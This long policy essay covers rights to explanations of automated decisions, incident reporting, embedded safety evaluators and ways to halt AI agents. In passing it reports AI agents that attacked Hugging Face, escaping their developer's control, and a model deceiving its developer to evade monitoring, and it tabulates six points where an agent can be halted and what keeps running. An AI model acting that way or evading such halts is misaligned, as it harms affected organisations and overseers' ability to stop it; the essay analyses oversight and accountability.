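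The company had told CK very little. It said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score, and the ruling became final. CK then asked the City of Vienna, the responsible authority, to enforce it. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had given her nothing new since the ruling.

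CK challenged the refusal, and the administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data behind each factor;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

To let CK verify all this, the expert added a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The suspicion arose because the information CK had received showed that she had very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not afford €10 a month.

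The Vienna court asked the EU Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. In February 2025, the Court of Justice answered that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. A complex formula or a description of every computational step does not meet that standard, because an ordinary person could not follow it. The company cannot refuse to give an explanation because the system is complex. For a profile like CK's, the Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. It also held that the company had to explain any gap between the favourable score it had shown her and the one it had used.

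The court also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person sees. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. In the benefits case, the vendor therefore could not defeat the woman's request just by marking its instructions to the model "confidential", but she might have to wait while the authority or a court examined them.

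The judgment gives people a broad right to information but does not help them get it quickly. CK won her case in Austria in October 2019, and in February 2025 she was still trying to find out what that ruling entitled her to. Even the normal one-month limit for a response is too long for someone whose rent is due next week.

The right also depends on a machine having taken the decision alone. The woman has a strong argument that one did, because the claims agent changed her payment status at 02:14 and no human saw the case until 09:05. Wendehorst and Dorffner's *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (2025), a legal opinion on the AI Act's own right to an explanation, describes an earlier judgment that also helps her. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice treated an automated credit score as a decision in itself where a third party's choice depended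 decisively on it. The rule would probably still cover her case if a caseworker had only given it a four-second click, but probably not if the caseworker had really examined the file.

This right may also become narrower. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. Kowalski reported in August 2026 that the European Parliament was still considering them and that further negotiations were likely. The Commission's draft would let an organisation refuse an access request from someone who abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An organisation might use that ground to refuse a claimant who wants the record so that she can win back her rent money. She could cite *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in response, where the court held that the main purpose of this information is to let people contest automated decisions.

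### What Article 86 requires today

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including public benefits, where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Wendehorst and Dorffner describe it as the Act's only individual right in the strict sense, and read it as deliberately wider than the GDPR's rule. In principle, it covers any use of a system's output that could substantially influence the decision, even if a human makes the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

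Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates.

But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. The amended Article 111(2) also limits which systems are covered. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules begin in December 2027, "this Regulation", apart from the prohibitions, applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. That includes every listed high-risk system in use today. Taken literally, these provisions leave Article 86 formally in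 force but binding on practically no deployer.

One counter-argument is that the EU postponed the rules largely because technical standards were late, and an agency doesn't need such standards to explain why it stopped a payment. A court might accept this argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 111(2), so a claimant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027.

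An agency that buys its claims agent in 2028 may also get the 2030 deadline for existing public-sector systems. The preamble extends the grace period to later copies of the same type and model if the design is unchanged and the vendor first sold that version before December 2027.

The provider's classification can also remove the right. A listed system does not count as high-risk if, for example, it only performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, and the provider makes that assessment itself. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that Article 86 does not cover a system exempted this way, but that a deployer of a high-risk system cannot avoid Article 86 by arguing that its own use was harmless.

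### Colorado and California

American rules on explaining decisions are older than today's AI systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which gives people notice of adverse credit decisions and a way to dispute the data behind them. Two states have since written broader rules for automated decisions.

Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaced the state's 2024 AI law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as employment, housing and lending. A deployer must tell people that it uses the technology. If the result is adverse, it must also describe the decision and the technology's part in it, in plain language and within 30 days. The person can then ask for more detail, correct wrong data and seek human review. People don't have to request the first explanation, which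 is an advantage over both European rights because many people will not know that there is anything to ask for.

Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with California's privacy regulations by the same date. A business must give a *pre-use notice* before it processes a person's data in this way. The notice must state the specific purpose, how the technology works, and the rights to opt out and to obtain access. If someone asks for access, the business must explain the logic and how it used the output, normally within 45 days and at most within 90.

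California's threshold is higher than Colorado's because the technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The regulations do not apply if a reviewer understands the output, considers other information and has authority to change the result. They also cover only businesses, so a state benefits agency would have no duty to the claimant under them.

### What an agent did in someone's name

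Suppose the woman uses an AI assistant on her phone to file her claim, and it enters her weekly wage as her monthly wage. The agency receives the claim as hers, and she sees only a message that the job is done. Article 50 entitles her to know that the assistant is an AI system, but she already knew that when she installed it. The explanation duties apply to organisations that take decisions about people, and nobody has taken one about her yet. She can ask the company behind the assistant for her personal data under the GDPR, but getting it a month later is much less useful than seeing the form before it is submitted.

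The obvious remedy is for the assistant to show the user the exact text and figures before it submits anything with legal or financial consequences, and to give her a receipt afterwards. The receipt would include a dated copy of the submission, the recipient's name and the last day on which she can withdraw or correct it. The company that runs the assistant should have this duty, because it controls the tool that sends the form. It should generate the receipt from the data actually sent, because a summary written by the model could repeat a mistake or leave it out.

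People would soon tire of getting a receipt for every step. An assistant that compares twenty train times doesn't need to report each search. The law could limit the duty to submissions, payments, contracts, deletions and messages to other people. The claims agent writes to employers and landlords for the agency rather than for the claimant, but it would still make sense to send her copies, because a letter to her landlord about her income can do damage she wouldn't otherwise hear about.

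### Whether explanations help people

Experiments on explanations give modest support for the duties above. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Some read causal explanations, which name the factor behind the result, and others read *counterfactual* explanations, which name a change that would have led to a different result. Those who read counterfactual explanations predicted the system's decisions better than people who got no explanation. They did no better than those who read causal explanations, but were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted them more. Agencies that test their letters by asking whether people like them may therefore not find out whether the letters help people understand the decisions.

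More detail can also make people worse at spotting errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants used a model's predictions to estimate apartment prices. Participants who could see inside a model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do. But participants who saw the workings were less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in. If the same is true of benefits decisions, a page of factors and weights could make a duplicated wage payment harder to notice.

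*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023) tested 267 participants' reactions to a loan decision. Explanations led participants to rate the information they received as fairer, and being able to contest the decision led them to rate the procedure as fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

None of these participants had lost any money, and none of the experiments measured whether people appealed a real decision or won. The results are still useful for wording a letter, but they are weak evidence that a right to an explanation leads to fewer wrong decisions.

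### Misleading explanations and the case for counterfactuals

Some researchers object that explanations of complex models are inaccurate as well as incomplete. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation which matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person who receives it cannot tell which. Rudin recommends using models that people can understand directly.

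Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest company could hide bias from two popular tools that estimate how much each input matters by altering the inputs and observing how the output changes. The altered cases often look unlike real ones, so the researchers built a classifier that detected them and judged them without using race, but used race to decide real cases. The tools' explanations then often failed to show that race mattered.

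Counterfactuals avoid part of this problem because they make a narrower claim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people the smallest change that would have produced the result they wanted. If *x* stands for the facts of the case and *f* for the decision rule, the task is to find new facts *x′* that

minimise d(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = the desired result,

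where d measures how far the new facts are from the real ones. Nobody has to describe what happens inside the model, and an auditor can check the claim by running the system on the changed facts.

But the choice of d matters a great deal. Suppose the income limit is €1,300 and the agent counted the woman's monthly wage of €940 twice, making €1,880. She would have kept her support if her counted income had been €580 lower, or if the agent had counted her wage once, which lowers the total by €940. A tool that looks for the smallest change in euros would give her the first explanation, which is accurate but doesn't reveal the agent's mistake, as the second would.

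Another difficulty is that a language model can reach different decisions from the same facts. The agency would have to run the changed case several times, with the same model version and register entries, and report a counterfactual only if the result stayed the same. On a day with 212 suspensions, ten runs for each would mean 2,120 runs on top of the day's 4,800 claims. That is feasible but wasteful, because adding up wages and comparing them with a limit doesn't require a language model. If the vendor uses ordinary program code for that step, the agency can remove each fact in turn, recalculate, and give an exact answer.

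The objection is therefore strongest against accounts of how a model "thinks", which a benefits claimant rarely needs. She needs the legal ground and the facts that the agency used, so she can dispute either. A technical explanation of a decision can be accurate even if the decision has no legal justification. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) makes a similar argument using a credit-scoring example. It finds the usual methods of generating explanations inadequate, calls for a broad reading of "explanation" in the law, and proposes "justifiable AI" as the aim.

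### Two letters about the same suspension

The following letter could arguably satisfy Articles 26(11) and 86 of the AI Act.

> We have suspended your housing support after an income review. As part of the review, a high-risk AI system compared your claim with data from other public bodies. The main reason for the decision was that your income exceeded the limit. You have rights under data protection law, including a right of access. Our privacy notice explains how to use them.

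Every sentence in the notice is true, but the woman cannot use it to challenge the decision. She believes her income is below the limit, but she cannot show that the agency is wrong without knowing what it counted. To find out, she has to make an access request and wait up to a month, and by then she will have missed her rent.

A claimant could act on this one:

> **We stopped your housing support on 24 March. If we made a mistake and you tell us by 27 March, we can pay you before your rent is due on 1 April.** An AI agent stopped your payment of €610 at 02:14, and nobody on our staff looked at your case first. The agent counted €1,880 of income for March, which is over the €1,300 limit. It found two payments in the national wage register: Northgate Bakery, 14 March, €940; and Northgate Bakery, 14 March, €940. If either payment is wrong, your income was €940 and you should still get the full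 €610. You can call us on the number above, or mark the wrong payment and send this letter back. You do not need a payslip. A caseworker who can restart your payment will answer within one working day. You can also appeal to the benefits tribunal for free until 24 April. You can see the full record of this decision by quoting reference 48-2210.

The agency can write the second letter without knowing that it made a mistake, because it only has to list the entries it counted. The woman will quickly recognise the duplicate because she knows that she was paid once. The letter contains almost nothing about how AI works, but it gives her a deadline that falls before the harm and asks her for something she can do at home.

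EU law already requires something closer to this letter in another field. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes the "statement of reasons" that online services must give users under the Digital Services Act when they restrict content or accounts. It must include the facts relied on, whether automated means were used, the legal or contractual ground, and clear information on redress. The user doesn't have to ask for it. Someone whose video a platform removes has a more detailed right to reasons under this law than the benefits claimant has under the AI Act, although national administrative law may well give the claimant more. Even with this prescribed list, studies have found large differences between the statements that platforms file.

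*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that India's data protection rules require a privacy notice to be separate from other information and understandable on its own. The rules also let people read the notice in English or any of the languages listed in India's constitution. A legislature could apply both requirements to benefit letters.

The agency should fill in the second letter from fields in the log. A language model could write a smoother letter, but it might misdescribe what the agent did, and the quality might vary with the recipient. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines such differences between demographic groups and offers a way to measure them without access to the model, so an outside auditor could test the agency's letters. The agency depends on the vendor for the right fields. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms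 to the Real World* (2026) proposes cards that a provider could supply with its system and a deployer could use to build its explanations.

The detailed letter could endanger the woman if she is hiding a job from a violent partner, because it puts her employer and wages on paper in a shared hallway. Claimants should therefore be able to choose a secure account or a collection point instead. The letter also shows dishonest claimants which records the agency checks, which is a reason to let the agency withhold particular entries during a fraud investigation, with a reviewer outside the investigating team approving each case. Withholding the entries from everyone would mostly hurt people whose employers have made a clerical mistake.

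## Reporting to regulators and the public

The detailed letter lets the woman spot the duplicated wage, but it covers only her own case. Suppose the agent suspended 212 payments that day, nine of them because Northgate Bakery's payroll software had sent its March wages twice. Each of the nine people receives an accurate letter and may conclude that the bakery made a mistake with her pay. Someone who sees all nine cases can tell that they share a cause and ask which other employers use the same software.

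Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was automated but did not use AI, lasted for years partly because its errors were handled case by case. From 2015 the welfare department unlawfully claimed debts from people by averaging their annual income over fortnights. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that tribunal members had rejected such debts in individual cases. But the department did not appeal, and the tribunal's first tier did not publish its decisions, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case.

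Individual letters also don't cover near misses. If the agent tries to suspend 3,000 payments at once and the database rejects the command, nobody loses money, so nobody gets a letter. Other people suffer harm without knowing that an AI system caused it. KJZZ reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that after the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI spent months reviewing its agents' activity and notifying organisations whose systems the agents had affected. An organisation that never noticed the intrusion could not have asked about it.

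### The chemical right-to-know law

The United States has had a reporting duty of this kind for chemicals since 1986. EPA's *Guide to the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act* (2025), from the US Environmental Protection Agency, traces the law to a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 3,700 people in 1984. A sister plant in West Virginia had a leak the following year that injured 134. The law's best-known product is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of what individual facilities release. A facility must report to it if it:

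- belongs to a covered industry;
- has the equivalent of ten or more full-time staff;
- manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way.

The list has over 800 chemicals and chemical categories, some with lower thresholds. By 1 July each year, the facility reports how much of each chemical it released into air, water and land in the previous year, and how much it recycled, treated or burned for energy. Anyone can look up the figures for free.

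A company may withhold only the specific identity of a chemical as a trade secret, and must still name the general class it belongs to. Health professionals who need the identity can obtain it. The law also requires companies to notify state and local authorities immediately after a dangerous release, and a company cannot claim trade secrets in that notice.

Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999. Investors seem to have put some pressure on companies. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that listed companies in the first inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the data came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

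It is unclear how much of the reported 45% decline was real, or how much of it the inventory caused. Air pollution rules became stricter in the same period, and the companies estimated their own releases. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, found that government air monitoring did not always show the large reductions that plants had reported, and that the figures for lead and nitric acid had statistical patterns suggesting inaccurate reports. The reporting thresholds also distort the totals, because a plant that goes from using 10,100 pounds of a chemical to 9,900 can stop reporting, and its releases then look like zero. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this effect could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. The inventory probably reduced pollution, but nobody has established by how much.

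A legislature could apply most of this design to AI systems that make decisions about people. The benefits agency, whose agent handles about 1.75 million claims a year, would publish how many payments the agent suspended, how many of those the agency later restored, why, and after how many days. The critics' findings also apply here. If the duty started at 10,000 decisions a year, an agency could split one system into several small ones to stay below the threshold. Auditors would also need data that the reporting team does not control, such as the tribunal's count of successful appeals.

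### Incident reporting laws

Annual totals arrive too late for a fault that is still spreading, so several AI laws also require reports of single incidents.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system causes death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | Largely left to member states | No duty to publish |
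| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Similar harms from the most powerful models, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the Act itself | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" with a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable public authority | $1 million per violation | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
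| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | A yearly report |
| Vietnam, AI law | A serious incident | "Promptly" | The competent authority, through a national portal | Fines under separate rules | Left to the government |

Article 73 is the only one of the European and American rules that clearly could cover the benefits agent. A wrongful suspension might count as a breach of fundamental-rights law if, for instance, the agent treated one nationality worse than others. The agency would have to inform the vendor, and the vendor would report to the authority. But Article 73, like Article 86, depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems. Even once those rules apply, the agent could decide another 72,000 claims in the 15 days allowed for the report.

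The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, adds detail to this duty. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches would arguably apply if an agent broke into another company's servers. Signatories must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains open, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Vietnam's has applied since March 2026 and covers deployers and users as well as developers, so it should bring in reports of incidents that developers don't know about.

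California's law has had the first serious test. SB 53 covers developers of *frontier models*, defined as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That result is unsurprising given the definitions in *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025). Two of the four kinds of reportable incident require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

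The fourth comes closest to a rule on near misses, because it requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. All of these terms are open to dispute, and the developer is the first to interpret them. A large developer that wrongly decides not to report risks a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the law counts a developer as large. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but the law sets no penalty for them.

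The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates earthquake and wildfire response. A report must give a date, explain why the incident qualifies, include a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and indicate whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The office must review it and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. But the law gives the office no power to demand the logs, inspect the developer or impose a fine, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Perez finds a similar limit across US state AI laws, which impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give no one the power to halt a system.

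It is easier to give the emergency office more expertise than to give it the power to demand more information. Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the state's main early decisions and recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's contributors, Michael Chen, has since joined the emergency office. But a specialist can do little with a three-sentence report without the right to ask for more.

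A lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that voluntary disclosure can leave out many incidents. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators of more than 80. If this is right, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. No court has tested the allegation, and the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit rests on public nuisance and unfair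 competition law, as CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

Few people now defend SB 53 as sufficient. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend it and "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would require incident reports at federal level and replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-September, it had not had a committee hearing.

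### Public registers

People can report an incident only if they know the system exists, and a public register is meant to make that known before anything goes wrong. Under Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act, providers of most listed high-risk systems must enter them in an EU database, and public bodies must register that they use them. In the benefits case, the vendor would describe the claims agent's purpose, the kind of information it uses and whether it is still on the market. The agency would add summaries of its fundamental rights and privacy impact assessments.

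A claimant could learn from the database that the agency uses an AI agent, and a journalist could find out which other agencies bought the same one. The agency's entry doesn't include how many payments the agent suspends, how often it is wrong, or any incidents. Systems for policing, migration and border control are listed in a non-public section, although the people they affect may have the least chance of discovering them any other way. The database also has little to list for now because the high-risk rules have been postponed.

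National registers are further along. The Netherlands has run a public algorithm register since December 2022, though the government did not make registration a general legal duty. The United Kingdom made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. That November, the Guardian found that no department had registered an AI system since the standard became mandatory, and a batch of records followed within weeks. An empty register can mislead people more than having no register, because they may take a missing entry as proof that no system is in use. A simple remedy would be to bar agencies from relying on an unregistered system's output against anyone.

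### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can only report what it has noticed and recognised as a problem. Evaluators with access to its internal systems can look for the rest. After the July attack, METR and Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI to do this. The researchers had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

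In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access like that of employees. A Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over the findings. The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

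Anthropic announced its terms for the outside evaluator METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Newer evaluators have narrower terms, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing one part of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

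OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information and delays to publication. Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them. A team of six will spend four months examining, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use and whether OpenAI would detect such attempts. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

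But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule is more worrying than the redactions. If an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test, there may be no document to prove it, and OpenAI would then decide whether readers find out.

Critics also object to OpenAI's control over which employees assessors can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that no standards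 for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The terms are an improvement on six days, but they are not what OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect, as Clubic reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners or negotiate what they may publish. An evaluator that upsets a company may not get another contract, and that risk can affect which questions even an honest evaluator asks. Legislation could remove some of this pressure. In 2026, Illinois passed the first US law requiring outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety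 pact* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would have a federal official license the independent organisations that assess AI companies, as WLRN explains in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Licensing keeps out unqualified firms, but evaluators would be more independent if the regulator also assigned them and paid them from a levy on the companies.

### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

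Employees often learn of a problem before any evaluator does. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Placing this burden on the company is a strong protection because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the developer has done in response.

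The protection, though, covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that this excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and staff in other roles. An engineer in another role who notices a disabled monitor would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The embedded evaluators also appear to fall outside the special protection. Connecticut has also passed a law to protect AI whistleblowers, but much of the frontier companies' safety staff works in California.

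In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack. In a public statement that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the reason given was "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni reported being accused of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Scripps News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that all three feared the dismissals would discourage former colleagues from speaking up.

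In a statement printed in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI instead attributes the dismissals to violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It denies that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns, and supports the letter's call to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that confidential information had been shared with an outside safety organisation, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further.

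The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, and the researchers say it has not told them either. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and it may have privacy reasons for not publishing the details. But those reasons would not explain withholding the details from the researchers themselves.

SB 53 might not have helped the researchers even if their account is correct. At least two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, so they could probably claim to be covered employees, but the law does not protect disclosures to METR. An employee who tells an evaluator too much may therefore have less protection than one who writes to the Attorney General, even though the company invited the evaluator in. Legislators could extend protection to disclosures made to accredited evaluators, and require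 employers to give written reasons for a dismissal within a few days.

### Confidentiality and tiered access

There are good reasons to keep some of this information from the public. If a report describes how an agent broke into a server, others could use it to break in the same way until the owner repairs the flaw. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response.

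Experience in aviation supports the argument that confidentiality encourages candid reporting. Pilots and air traffic controllers have sent reports of near misses to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA, which has no power to punish them, runs the system and removes names before publishing reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, unless an accident or crime was involved. This is a reason to protect the people who report, but it gives little support to withholding the name of a company that had a legal duty to report and whose product harmed somebody.

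Trade secrecy is the weakest reason for withholding information when the information itself describes the risk. One of the Reuters sources in The Indian Express said of evaluations that information a company regards as crucial property can also be needed to judge how dangerous a model is. The chemical law handles this by limiting what can be kept secret. On the same principle, the benefits vendor could withhold the wording of its instructions to the model, but not the number of people wrongly suspended or the type of fault.

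For the remaining secrets, tiered access can work for reports as it does for logs. METR has tried this with Anthropic's risk reports. In an October review, METR (2025) read the full and redacted versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by a model and judged the redactions justified on balance. It checked the redactions in a later report against four criteria (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to rely only on the company's description of what it removed.

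SB 53 does not provide for an independent reader of its incident reports. The legislature and the governor will receive yearly totals without company names, but so few companies train models large enough for the law to cover that the totals may either identify a company by accident or be too vague to use. A better arrangement would give the regulator the full report and the logs within days, let an independent evaluator check what the public version leaves out, and set a date on which each redaction expires. For example, if a benefits vendor redacted a security flaw in March and repaired it in April, the redaction could expire in May so that the public could read about the flaw.

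## Building systems that can be stopped

A public report on wrongful suspensions doesn't end them. Somebody also has to be able to halt the claims agent, which is difficult because the agent combines a language model, which only produces text, with an ordinary program, which reads the text and acts on it. When the model writes a command to suspend a payment, nothing changes until the program sends that command to the agency's database, using login details that the program holds.

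The two parts usually run on different companies' servers, so halting one leaves the other running. Perez points out that the division also helps, because the program is conventional software. Nobody can be sure what the model will write next, but closing the program's account or cutting its connection will stop the program whatever the model writes.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where a halt can act.

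| Place | Who usually controls it | What the halt stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model company | New text and new commands | Commands that the model has already issued |
| Access to tools | Deployer | The agent's use of that tool | The program, which may retry or find another tool |
| The agent's server | Deployer or host | The program that carries out commands | The model; someone can also restart the program elsewhere |
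| The model's servers | Model company | All answers from the model | The program, with its pending commands |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Any computing on those processors | Anything on other chips |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything on that equipment | Anything running elsewhere |

The model company can halt the model's output selectively, refusing one customer's requests while still serving the rest. Switching off the model's servers affects everyone who uses them. Stopping a model through its chips is mostly theoretical so far. Export controls restrict who may buy advanced processors, but they do not let governments switch off processors that a company already has. Cutting the power is possible but crude, and it may corrupt the logs that investigators will need.

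Halting the agent at any of these places does not undo what it has already done in other systems, such as sending letters or changing records.

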